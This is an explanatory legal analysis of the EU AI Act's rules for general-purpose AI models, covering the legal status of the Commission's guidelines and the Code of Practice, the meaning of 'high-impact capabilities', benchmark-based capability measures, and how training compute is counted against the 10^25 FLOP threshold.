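# How much legal weight Commission guidelines and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice carry in interpreting the EU AI Act

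## The Act, the guidelines and the code: what each document is

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its rules concern AI systems, such as a program that sorts job applications. Chapter V covers the large models that companies build such systems on. It puts duties on "providers", the companies that develop those models and place them on the EU market, whether or not they have an office in the EU.

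Chapter V is brief, and two later texts explain how to apply it. In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines on which models and companies the chapter covers. In the same month a group of independent experts finished the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a list of measures that providers can take to comply. Neither text is law, but the Commission alone enforces Chapter V, and it announced in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that it would base its enforcement on the interpretation they contain. A provider that disregards the guidelines therefore takes a risk, even though doing so breaks no rule. How far a provider can rely on or depart from either text depends first on what kind of document it is.

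### Models, FLOP and systemic risk

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many different products. The model behind a chatbot is the usual example, since the same model can also draft contracts, write software or translate. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before market release.

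That definition contains no numerical threshold, but the Commission's guidelines do. The Commission will normally regard a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. (FLOPS with a capital S usually means steps per second, a measure of a computer's speed.) Training compute is the total number of these steps used to train the model. It typically grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, multiplied by the number of training examples, so doubling both requires about four times the compute.

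The 10^23 FLOP figure is only an indication of whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission gives the example of a speech transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP. The model meets the criterion because it exceeds that figure and outputs text, but it still falls outside Chapter V if transcription is all it does well. In exceptional cases, a model below the figure is general-purpose because it can perform a wide range of tasks.

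Some general-purpose models carry heavier duties because of what the Act calls systemic risk. This is a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, with a significant effect on the EU market and the potential to spread at scale through products built on the model. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Because these are difficult to measure, the legislators added a presumption. *Article 51*, a page of the European Commission's online edition of the Act, states that a model is presumed to have them if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the figure for counting as general-purpose. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk, using criteria in an annex to the Act.

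Under Article 53 of the Act (European Commission online edition), every provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Under Article 55 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*), the provider of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware with adequate cybersecurity.

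Classifying a model as one with systemic risk also removes an exemption for open-source developers. Article 53 exempts them from the two documentation duties if they publish the model's parameters and let anyone use, modify and share it.

### Which text prevails over which

EU legal texts are ranked. Each must comply with those above it, and if two conflict, the higher one prevails.

| Text | Who writes it | Who can change it | Legally binding? |
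|---|---|---|---|
| EU Treaties | The Member States | The Member States | Yes |
| The AI Act | Parliament and Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Parliament and Council, on a new proposal | Yes |
| Delegated acts | The Commission, under a power in the Act; Parliament or Council can object | The Commission, subject to the same right to object | Yes |
| Implementing acts | The Commission, under the control of a committee of Member State representatives | The Commission, by the same procedure | Yes |
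| The guidelines | The Commission | The Commission | No |
| The code | Independent experts, in a process open to companies and other interested parties | Participants in a review that the AI Office facilitates | No |

Delegated and implementing acts rank equally below the Act but serve different purposes. The Commission uses delegated acts, under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, to supplement or amend non-essential parts of a law. It uses implementing acts to set uniform conditions for carrying a law out. Guidelines are not on the Treaty's list of legal acts. Lawyers call them soft law, meaning official texts that are not binding but may still have legal effects, and the EU courts have developed a body of case law on those effects.

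The two compute figures show what the ranking means in practice. The 10^25 figure is in the Act. The Commission must amend it when technical progress makes that necessary, but only through a delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has 10^25. The 10^23 figure is only in the guidelines. The Commission changed it on its own authority between the public consultation and the final text, after deciding that some of the smaller models in its reference list were unrepresentative because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research. It could change the figure again by publishing a new version. A provider who thinks 10^23 is the wrong test for its model can argue from the definition in Article 3(63), but anyone who argues that 10^25 is the wrong number has to challenge the Act itself.

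Article 53(5) also allows the Commission to adopt a delegated act, which would bind everyone, setting measurement and calculation methods for providers' technical documentation. However, the Commission published its July 2025 method for estimating training compute in an annex to the guidelines, so the method has the same legal status as the guidelines.

The guidelines and the code also serve different purposes, so they seldom overlap. A company uses the guidelines to find out whether Chapter V applies to it: whether its model is general-purpose, whether the company is the provider, and whether an open-source exemption is available. The code becomes useful once the company knows that Chapter V applies. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the transparency and copyright chapters cover the duties in Article 53, and any provider can use them.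 The safety and security chapter covers Article 55 and matters only to the few providers whose models have systemic risk. Signing the code is voluntary and mainly gives a provider a recognised way to show compliance.

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models. The AI Board, which consists of Member State representatives, advises the Commission and gives an opinion on whether a code is adequate. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, as the Commission acknowledges in the guidelines.

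The Act's definitions treat every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out these definitions with the latest changes marked. If a provider gets the same answer from the AI Office and from the guidelines, both answers therefore come from the Commission, and one does not independently confirm the other.

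### Dates and versions

The guidelines and the code appeared in the weeks before the duties in Chapter V began to apply. The Commission consulted the public on the guidelines from 22 April to 22 May 2025 and showed an earlier version to the AI Board on 30 June. The code came out on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the Board later confirmed that it was an adequate tool for showing compliance.

The guidelines followed on 18 July 2025 as document C(2025) 5045. On the page where it published them, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission stated that it had approved "the content of the draft". It formally adopted the guidelines on 19 November 2025 as C(2025) 7719. Many commentaries from the summer of 2025 cite the July number, but the November number is the one to cite in a dispute, since the earlier document was formally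 a draft.

The Commission proposed amending the Act itself on the same November day, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Most of it concerns AI systems, but the important change for general-purpose models is to Article 56(6), the provision on codes of practice. The original wording, still available at artificialintelligenceact.eu, allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and "give it a general validity within the Union", which could have moved the code into the binding part of the table above. Parliament and Council removed this power, explaining in recital 41 that codes "have limited legal effect" and so do not need approval in that form.

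Under *Article 56* as amended, the Commission can lay down common rules by implementing act if no adequate code exists. Those rules would bind providers, but they would be separate from the code.

The November 2025 version of the guidelines appears to be the current one. In it, the Commission promised to review the guidelines as technology and the market develop, but its pages on the guidelines list no later version, and its edition of the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026 still links to guidelines under the same title. The November 2025 text predates the amended Act, so anything in it about the status of codes is worth checking against the new Article 56(6).

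The European Commission's overview page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, gives the dates for compliance and enforcement. Providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers started on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that these powers include evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

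So if a company released one model in May 2025 and another in September 2025, the duties have applied to the September model since its release, and the Commission can now enforce them. The company still has until August 2027 to bring the May model into compliance.

### Two presumptions that people confuse

The word "presumption" has two unrelated senses in Chapter V, and confusing them leads to mistakes about what the code can do.

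The compute presumption in Article 51(2) concerns classification and works against the provider. If a company trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the Commission can treat the model as having high-impact capabilities based on compute alone, without testing it. If the company believes that its model lacks those capabilities, it has to make that case itself.

Under the presumption of conformity in Articles 53(4) and 55(2), a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. The European standardisation organisations write these technical standards at the Commission's request. If such a standard covered the cybersecurity duty in Article 55 and the same company followed it, the Commission would have to start from the assumption that the company meets that duty. The company would still have to show by other means that it had met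 any duties the standard didn't cover, such as assessing systemic risks properly.

Neither presumption affects the other. A model stays in the systemic-risk class even if its provider fully follows a standard, and a provider that successfully contests the classification is freed from the duties in Article 55 but has not shown that it meets those in Article 53.

The code triggers neither presumption, because it has no bearing on how much compute a company used and is not a harmonised standard. The European Union's legislators wrote in recital 41 that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Some confusion is understandable, because the European Commission writes that signatories "can show they comply with the AI Act by adhering to the code", which sounds close to such a presumption. Following the code gives a company an accepted way to present its evidence, but the Commission does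 not have to start by assuming that the evidence is sufficient.

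## Reading "high-impact capabilities" from the Act itself

If a provider and the Commission disagree about whether a model has high-impact capabilities, a court would start with the Act, since neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court. The relevant provisions are short and leave much open to interpretation.

### How the provisions fit together

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities relative to other models, as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" models. The definition doesn't specify any abilities, test score or amount of compute, so anyone applying it has to first decide which other models to compare with.

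Under Article 51(1), a model is classified as having systemic risk if it meets either of two conditions. Point (a) covers models that have high-impact capabilities, evaluated with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). Point (b) covers models that the Commission decides have capabilities or impact equivalent to those in point (a). The Commission can make that decision on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the scientific panel of independent experts.

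For a decision under point (b), the Commission must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII. Five concern the model itself: its number of parameters, its training data, its training compute, the types of input and output it handles, and its results in benchmarks and other evaluations. The other two concern its reach among businesses and individual users. If at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to a model, the Commission must presume that the model has a high impact on the internal market. This presumption settles only one of the seven criteria, so it doesn't by itself put the model in the systemic-risk class.

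The compute presumption in Article 51(2) applies to point (a). The legal test there is capability, and compute is only evidence of it, so a provider can try to rebut the presumption. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and used by 50,000 European businesses falls outside the presumption, but the Commission could designate it under point (b).

Recitals 110 to 112, in the Act's explanatory introduction, give the reasoning. Recital 111 describes training compute as one of the relevant approximations of capability, given the state of the art when the Act entered into force. Recital 112 explains that a provider may have to notify the Commission before training ends because it allocates computing resources in advance and so can know that the model will cross the threshold. Recitals help with interpretation, but the Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that they have no binding force and cannot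 justify a departure from the articles.

Recitals 110 and 111 tie systemic risk to both capability and reach, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, but Article 3(65) limits it to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of models. The Joint Research Centre's *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's in-house science service, covers risks such as bias in a very widely used model. A mediocre model can also be biased, so it is hard to call that risk specific to high-impact capabilities. If the Commission designated a model based on user numbers alone, the provider would have a serious argument that the designation went beyond the definition.

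### How a court would read the definition

In *CILFIT* (1982), the Court of Justice held that all language versions of EU law are equally authentic, and that a court must read each provision in its context and in the light of its objectives, as EU law stands when the court applies the provision. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) applies the usual methods (wording, context and purpose) to one commitment in the code. It also uses the general principles of proportionality and *effet utile* (favouring the reading that gives a provision practical effect). The Court also looks at drafting history, mostly to confirm a reading it has reached by other means.

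The wording of Article 3(64) makes clear that the standard is relative and concerns what a model can do. It leaves open the date of the comparison, how many models count as "the most advanced", and whether a model has to match them in every capability. It is therefore unclear whether a model that leads the field in chemistry but is ordinary at everything else would meet the standard.

The Commission's duty under Article 51(3) to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art would make little sense if the legislators had meant to fix the frontier as it stood in 2024. The reference to benchmarks in Article 51(1)(a) suggests that capabilities should be judged by measured performance rather than reputation or price.

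The Act's purpose is of limited help because Article 1 combines a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights with support for innovation. The Commission would rely on protection to argue for a broad class of models, and a provider would rely on innovation to argue for a narrow one.

There is little drafting history to consult, because the Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models and negotiators agreed the two-tier system in closed talks that ended in December 2023. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, another study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) think the 10^25 figure was probably meant to capture the most advanced models at the time of drafting. That is consistent with an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.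 Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that the 2026 amendments did not change Articles 51 and 52. A party could cite that as approval of the existing wording, but it is weak evidence because the amendments were mostly about AI systems.

The language versions differ slightly on the word "recorded". The French text has *enregistrées*, a direct equivalent, while the German has *festgestellten*, which is closer to "established" or "found". A German reader would more naturally think of capabilities that somebody has verified, so no party could safely base an argument on the English word alone.

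### Which models are "the most advanced"

Suppose a company releases a model in 2025 that is as capable as any other, and by 2027 twenty better ones are on the market. Its capabilities haven't changed, but they no longer match those of the most advanced models.

On one reading, a model is always compared with the current frontier. The definition has no date, Article 51(1)(a) uses the present tense (the model "has" the capabilities), and the heavier duties are meant for the most advanced models. On the other, a model is compared with the frontier at the time of its release. A provider needs to know its duties at launch, and Article 52 requires it to notify the Commission, and make any case against classification, at that early stage.

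The European Commission combines elements of both readings in its guidelines. It expects the required level to change as capabilities increase, but it assesses a contested model against the most advanced models "at the time of notification". For new models this is probably right, since under both readings the required level rises from one year's releases to the next. The readings differ on whether an old model can leave the class.

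The best argument that it cannot is that the legislators provided for reassessment only of designated models. Under Article 52(5), the provider of a model that the Commission has designated on the Annex XIII criteria can ask for a reassessment after six months, citing new reasons. Article 52 contains nothing similar for a model classified under point (a). The compute presumption also doesn't lapse over time, because the amount of compute used to train a model never falls. A further, practical concern is that if a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack in 2025, it can still do so after better models appear.

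The argument for letting a model leave the systemic-risk category starts from the Act's definitions. A systemic risk has to be specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model that no longer has those capabilities cannot present a systemic risk in the Act's sense, even if it is dangerous in the ordinary sense. The Commission must also keep its published list of systemic-risk models up to date, according to its *Article 52* page, which is at least compatible with removing some. Erben and colleagues add that a once risky model may become less risky as society builds defences, partly with the help of newer AI.

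The text seems to allow a model to leave the class in principle, but it sets out no procedure for this. A provider that wants an old model removed would have to persuade the Commission or wait for a higher threshold, and would be unwise to stop meeting its Article 55 duties in the meantime.

The presumption already fits the definition poorly. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models with estimated training compute of at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it could not confidently rule out, without counting fine-tuned variants separately. The 33 range from Inflection-2, at almost exactly 10^25, to xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, or 46 times the threshold. It is difficult to describe both as among the most advanced models of 2025, yet the presumption applies equally to every model above the threshold.

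These figures are estimates. Where developers disclosed too little, Epoch AI often inferred compute from benchmark results. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put a model near the threshold on the wrong side of it.

The total is almost certainly much higher by now. Extrapolating from past trends, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range of roughly 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. All of them would also exceed 10^25 FLOP.

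Erben and colleagues proposed using compute thresholds to pick out the top 10 to 20 models. They recommended raising the current threshold to 10^26 because it covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* uses "frontier" for models that were in the top 10 by training compute at release. Neither number has any basis in the Act, but a court that had to give "most advanced" an ordinary meaning would find it easier to defend a group of that size than one of fifty or more.

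### Measuring capability with benchmarks

If capability is the legal test, it should be directly measurable. In October 2025, the European Commission (2025) announced six studies on such questions by a pool of outside experts that its Joint Research Centre had set up. The studies informed the guidelines, but they express their authors' views, not the Commission's.

The most relevant paper is *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* by Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025). They ran 33 models on four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (knowledge across many subjects), GPQA-diamond (hard science questions), MATH-level-5 (difficult mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). They then reduced each model's scores to a single number using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that best captures the differences between models.

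To calculate it, the researchers express each benchmark result as a fraction between 0 and 1 and multiply it by a weight. GPQA-diamond has the largest weight, at 3.27, followed by MMLU-Pro at 2.60, MATH-level-5 at 2.30 and HumanEval at 1.98. They then add up the four products and subtract 5.25.

The regulator turns the score into a yes-or-no answer by picking a reference model, and any model that scores at least as high has high-impact capabilities. Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.99, only as an illustration. To save money, they would have providers test in stages and stop early with weak models. If a model scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro, for instance, its provider would not need to run any more tests.

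The ranking held up fairly well. The single score accounted for 69% of the variation in the results, and removing any one benchmark changed the order of the models only slightly (a rank correlation of at least 0.91, where 1 means an identical order). But the researchers call the exercise a proof of concept, and the score can understate a model's ability. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came third from last because it kept running out of space before answering.

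Setting these scores beside Epoch AI's compute figures shows how loosely the two measures fit together:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Probably below 10^25 | 3.11 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.11 |
| GPT-4o (reference model) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.52 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 | 0.49 |

o3-mini scored highest of the 33 models, but Epoch AI thinks it probably falls below the threshold because it is small. Llama 3.1-405B is well above the threshold but scored lower than the reference model. On this measure, the presumption would have covered some models without high-impact capabilities and missed some that had them.

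The choice of reference model matters even more than the statistics. With GPT-4o as the reference, nine of the 33 models qualify. With o1-preview, an early version of the model that Hobbhahn and colleagues considered a more realistic reference by July 2025, only two do. They leave that choice to the enforcement authority, as a matter of law, policy and risk, so their method shows the consequences of each answer to the dispute over "most advanced" but cannot resolve it.

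They also recommended updating the benchmarks and the threshold every six months, and accepted that some models would drop out of the class as the threshold rose. By that schedule, the 2025 figures are long out of date. A provider could use the method today, but would need harder tests and a newer reference model.

Another Joint Research Centre study, by Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025), proposes combining a capability trigger with safety benchmarks, which test for dangers such as help with cyberattacks. Only models above a set capability level, or models for high-risk uses, would go through the more expensive safety tests. That may be sensible policy, but Article 51(1)(a) depends on capability alone, so a good safety result would not take a model outside it.

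### What counts as "recorded"

The word "recorded" applies only to the models used as the benchmark. The model under assessment must match or exceed their capabilities, but the definition does not require its own capabilities to have been recorded. A provider therefore cannot avoid classification by declining to test its model.

It is less clear whose records count. A provider would argue for published results, since it cannot compare its model with scores it has never seen. The Commission could answer that providers give it confidential information and that the definition doesn't require publication. The German wording somewhat supports the Commission, because a capability can be established without being public.

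This matters most for models that companies keep to themselves. If an unreleased model is far ahead of everything on the market, including it in the comparison would raise the standard and take some released models out of the class. Article 3(63) points against including it, because it excludes pre-release research models from the definition of a general-purpose AI model. A model outside that definition cannot be one of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. But Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover models that companies never release. If that is correct for a model that a company uses in its everyday business, the research exclusion does not keep that model's capabilities out of the comparison.

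Test conditions raise a similar problem. The DeepSeek-R1 result accurately recorded a failed test, but it showed very little about the model. *Effet utile* suggests that a court should disregard such results, because otherwise a badly run test could lower the threshold for all models.

### Whether a model below 10^25 FLOP can qualify without a decision

A small model with excellent scores, such as o3-mini in early 2025, raises the question of whether Article 51(1)(a) applies automatically or only once the Commission designates the model.

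The wording of Article 51(1) favours automatic application. A model enters the class if it meets "any" of the conditions, and only point (b) mentions a Commission decision. A presumption is also only an easier way to prove a fact. If compute were the only way to satisfy point (a), the reference to technical tools and benchmarks would have no function. The European Commission appears to accept this in its guidelines, where it writes that the classification applies as soon as a model meets either condition.

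Legal certainty weighs against this. The Commission can fine providers who breach their duties, and a provider can hardly know that it has crossed a line when no official benchmark or reference model exists. The guidelines leave these tools to future delegated acts. Until then, the Commission treats compute as the basic trigger for notification, with a separate rule for modified models. Point (b) also lets the Commission deal with capable models below the threshold through a reasoned decision that the provider can read and contest.

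Whether point (a) applies automatically affects when the Article 55 duties start. If it does, they start when the model first has high-impact capabilities, possibly months before anyone notices. Under the guidelines, the duties for a model that the Commission designates on the Annex XIII criteria start when the provider learns of the decision. The text better supports the automatic reading, but a court would probably be reluctant to uphold a fine for the earlier period unless the provider plainly knew that its model had those capabilities. A provider in this position would do well to keep a dated note of its benchmark results and of why it thought its model fell short.

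### What "used for its training" covers

Article 51(2) refers to the cumulative amount of computation used for a model's training. Suppose a company spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on training a model and another 3 × 10^24 on running a larger model to generate training data for it. Including the computation used to generate the data raises the total from below the threshold to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it.

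The broader reading, which counts the computation used to generate synthetic data, is stronger than the narrower one. The word "cumulative" must add something, and recital 111 includes computation for activities meant to improve capabilities before deployment, such as synthetic data generation. A provider could argue that "its" limits the count to the steps that adjust this model's own parameters, that running another model is not training, and that a recital cannot widen an article. But the article is ambiguous, so the recital explains it without contradicting it. Failed experiments and updates after release are harder cases.

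The Act's purpose also favours counting compute broadly, because companies no longer put nearly all their compute into the first large training run. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek spent about 20% of R1's compute on later training to improve its reasoning. They would count all compute that contributes directly to the released model's parameters, with specific exclusions. The counting rules in the Commission's guidelines are only its interpretation of Article 51(2).

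The meaning of "floating-point operation" is also open to argument. Article 3(67) defines it as any mathematical operation "or assignment" involving floating-point numbers. Read literally, this would include storing a number, which engineers normally don't count, and exclude training steps done in whole-number arithmetic. A court looking at the definition's purpose would probably follow the engineers' practice on storage, but the exclusion of whole-number arithmetic could be disputed if companies moved much of their training to it.

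### Questions that only interpretation can settle

Better benchmarks and more accurate compute estimates will not answer the following questions, because they turn on the meaning of the Act:

- Does "most advanced" refer to the frontier today or when the provider releases or notifies the model, and how many models belong to it?
- Must a model match the leaders across the board, or is one field enough?
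- Can a model that entered the class under Article 51(1)(a) leave it as the frontier moves?
- Do unpublished results and unreleased models count towards the capabilities "recorded"?
- Does Article 51(1)(a) apply to a model below 10^25 FLOP without a Commission decision?
- Which computation, beyond adjusting the model's own parameters, is "used for its training"?
- Can the Commission designate a model because of its reach alone?

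## Counting training compute and notifying the Commission under the guidelines

In the annex to the guidelines, the Commission gives its own answer to one of these questions, which computation is "used for its training", and two methods for estimating the total. The main text adds rules on when to notify the Commission, when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider, and how much compute suggests that a model is general-purpose. A few of these rules repeat the Act, most fill gaps in it, and some have no basis in its wording.

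The paragraph numbers below are those of the guidelines as adopted in November 2025, whose Slovak version is the European Commission's *Usmernenia Komisie o rozsahu povinností poskytovateľov modelov AI na všeobecné účely* (2025). In the English text of July 2025, the Commission mistakenly numbered three list items as paragraphs, so the numbers from paragraph 21 on are one to three too high. For example, the rule on how accurate an estimate must be is paragraph 123 in the July text but paragraph 120 in the adopted one.

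### Two ways of counting

Paragraph 115 gives "training compute" two meanings. To find out whether a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a provider counts cumulative compute, including compute used only to prepare the training data. For a model without systemic risk, a provider counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters.

Suppose a company trains a small language model with 9 × 10^22 FLOP and spends another 3 × 10^22 on generating its training data. Only the first figure counts toward the 10^23 indicator, so the model falls just below it. If the company included the data generation by mistake, it would get 1.2 × 10^23 and conclude that its model was probably general-purpose.

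The Act's only compute threshold is 10^25, so the broad count is the only one needed to apply it. The narrow count has no counterpart in the Act and became necessary when the Commission added its own thresholds.

### What counts towards 10^25 FLOP

Providers should generally count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities (paragraph 116). This closely follows the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, which gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. Pre-training is the first, large training run that builds a model's general abilities, and fine-tuning is later training on more specific material.

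The Commission considers a complete list impossible because techniques change too fast. It gives these examples instead:

| Compute spent on | Counts? | Paragraph | Relation to the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes | 116 | Repeats recital 111 |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Yes | 117 | Repeats recital 111 |
| Generated samples that the company then discards | Yes | 117 | Fills a gap |
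| Training existing weights that the company merges or builds on | Yes | 118 | Fills a gap |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No | 119 | No anchor; recital 111 makes no such exception |
| Evaluations and tests that only diagnose the model | No | 119 | Follows from recital 111, since they don't enhance capabilities |
| Research that helps only through lessons people learn from it | No | 119 | Fills a gap |
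| Training a larger model that the new one learns from | No | 119 | No anchor |
| Training helper models, such as one that scores answers | No | 119 | No anchor |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No | 119 | Fills a gap |

The rule on discarded samples can make a large difference to the compute total. In the Commission's example, a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the compute for all 100 counts because the company needed them all to find those 10. But compute for a failed data-generation experiment doesn't count if the company discards the results. If a company generates a large batch and trains on only a small part of it, the compute for the whole batch appears to count under paragraph 117, so the company needs records of which batches it used and which it abandoned.

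Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well, raises the same issue. The Commission doesn't mention these attempts by name, but they are generated data used in training, so counting them is safer. Helper models also have to run during this process. Paragraph 119 exempts only the compute used to train them, so the compute used to run them probably falls under the general rule.

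The exception for public synthetic data exists because a provider may be unable to tell such data apart from other public data. That reason makes sense for text collected from the web, but much less for a dataset that the provider generated and then published, since the provider knows where the data came from and how much compute it took to generate. The wording of paragraph 119 nevertheless covers both cases. If a company published its dataset only to stay below the threshold, the Commission could argue that the reason for the exception did not apply.

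The guidelines also make a generous exception for distillation, in which a company trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, called the parent. If the parent took 10^26 FLOP to train and the company spends 4 × 10^24 on the smaller model, including generating training text with the parent, only the 4 × 10^24 counts. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's general rule, because the parent's training plainly contributes to what the smaller model can do. The exception applies even if the Commission regards the two as the same model.

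Anyone who builds on existing weights, meaning the parameters of a finished model, must add the compute used to train them to their own total. A company that merges two separately trained models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each has a model of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the two models are variants of the same base model, it would be odd to count the base model's compute twice, since the original developer used it only once. Paragraph 118 doesn't cover this case.

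Compute used to train a model after its release still counts. Under paragraph 22, everything the provider does to a model after the start of the large pre-training run belongs to the same model, and under paragraph 30 the provider should monitor compute for as long as the model exists. A model released at 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP crosses the threshold if its provider later uses another 5 × 10^23 FLOP to upgrade it. The provider could object that recital 111 covers only activities "prior to deployment". The Commission could reply that Article 51(2) contains no such limit and that the provider trains each upgrade before deploying it. Both arguments are reasonable, so a provider that relies on the narrower reading should expect a dispute.

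### The two estimation methods

The Act sets a threshold for training compute but no method for measuring it. Providers may use any method, and the Commission describes two in its guidelines (paragraphs 121 to 129).

The hardware method starts from the chips. The formula is:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute, N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is the maximum number of operations one chip can theoretically perform per second, and U is the share of that maximum the provider achieves in practice. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

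One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 1 billion parameters, trained for 370,000 chip-hours (1.33 × 10^9 chip-seconds) on H100 processors. The chip's theoretical maximum is 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, and the Commission assumes that the company achieved half of that rate. Multiplying the chip-seconds by the halved rate gives 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

The architecture method starts from the model. During training, a model first processes a piece of text and makes a prediction (a forward pass), and then the software works out how to adjust each parameter (a backward pass). The provider multiplies the number of these full passes by the number of operations in each. For a dense transformer, the standard design in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, there is a shortcut:

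C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (word fragments). The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter per token in the forward pass (a multiplication and an addition) and about four in the backward pass. The Commission gives no formula for the compute used to generate synthetic data, but generation needs only forward passes, so a reasonable estimate is 2 × P × D, where D is the number of tokens generated.

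A company that keeps only one in ten generated tokens therefore uses 20 operations per parameter to generate each token it keeps, and only 6 to train on it. For a model that learns mostly from its own filtered output, generation can take more compute than the training step.

The shortcut leaves out the operations that relate tokens to one another, which grow with the length of the text the model processes at once. The Commission therefore limits it to "large" models, but the test in its footnote is too weak. It compares the number of parameters with one-twelfth of the number of tokens in that text, so a model with 200 billion parameters would pass with inputs of up to 2.4 trillion tokens. Kaplan and colleagues' *Scaling laws for neural language models* (2020), which the Commission cites for the formula, uses the width of the model's layers instead of the number of parameters. That width is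 usually in the thousands or tens of thousands. A provider that trains on very long documents should add the missing operations to its count.

Operations count equally whatever their numerical precision (paragraph 122), so a company can't reduce its total by calculating with fewer digits. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* also describes both methods. It notes that compute is difficult to estimate for complex architectures and that standardised methods are needed.

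### The 30% margin

Under paragraph 120, an estimate is acceptable if, in the provider's best judgement, it differs from the true figure by no more than 30% of the reported estimate. The provider should document its assumptions, its method and the remaining uncertainty. The Act contains no such margin, since Article 51(2) refers to compute "greater than" 10^25. But some tolerance is hard to avoid if providers have to estimate before they train.

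For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the margin of error is wide enough that the true figure could be on the other side of the threshold. If a provider reports 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, for example, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.7 × 10^24 to 1.25 × 10^25.

The Commission compares the provider's estimate with the threshold, not the top of the estimate's range. A provider with an honest estimate of 9.6 × 10^24 therefore doesn't have to notify, but it has to keep monitoring. If better data later shows that the true figure is 1.1 × 10^25, the provider can't use the margin as a reason not to notify, because it knows that the model has crossed the threshold.

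### A worked example

A company plans to train a dense model with 200 billion parameters on 7 trillion tokens. Of these, 800 billion will be synthetic, which the company will select as the best of 2 trillion tokens generated by an already trained model of the same size. After pre-training, the company will post-train the model with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It estimates the compute for post-training from its hardware plans.

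| Activity | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 200 billion × 7 trillion | 8.4 × 10^24 |
| Generating synthetic data | 2 × 200 billion × 2 trillion | 0.8 × 10^24 |
| Post-training | Hardware method | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Total | | 1.04 × 10^25 |

The total is above 10^25, so the compute presumption applies and the company must notify the Commission. Without the compute used to generate the synthetic data, the total would be 9.6 × 10^24 and the company would only have to monitor it.

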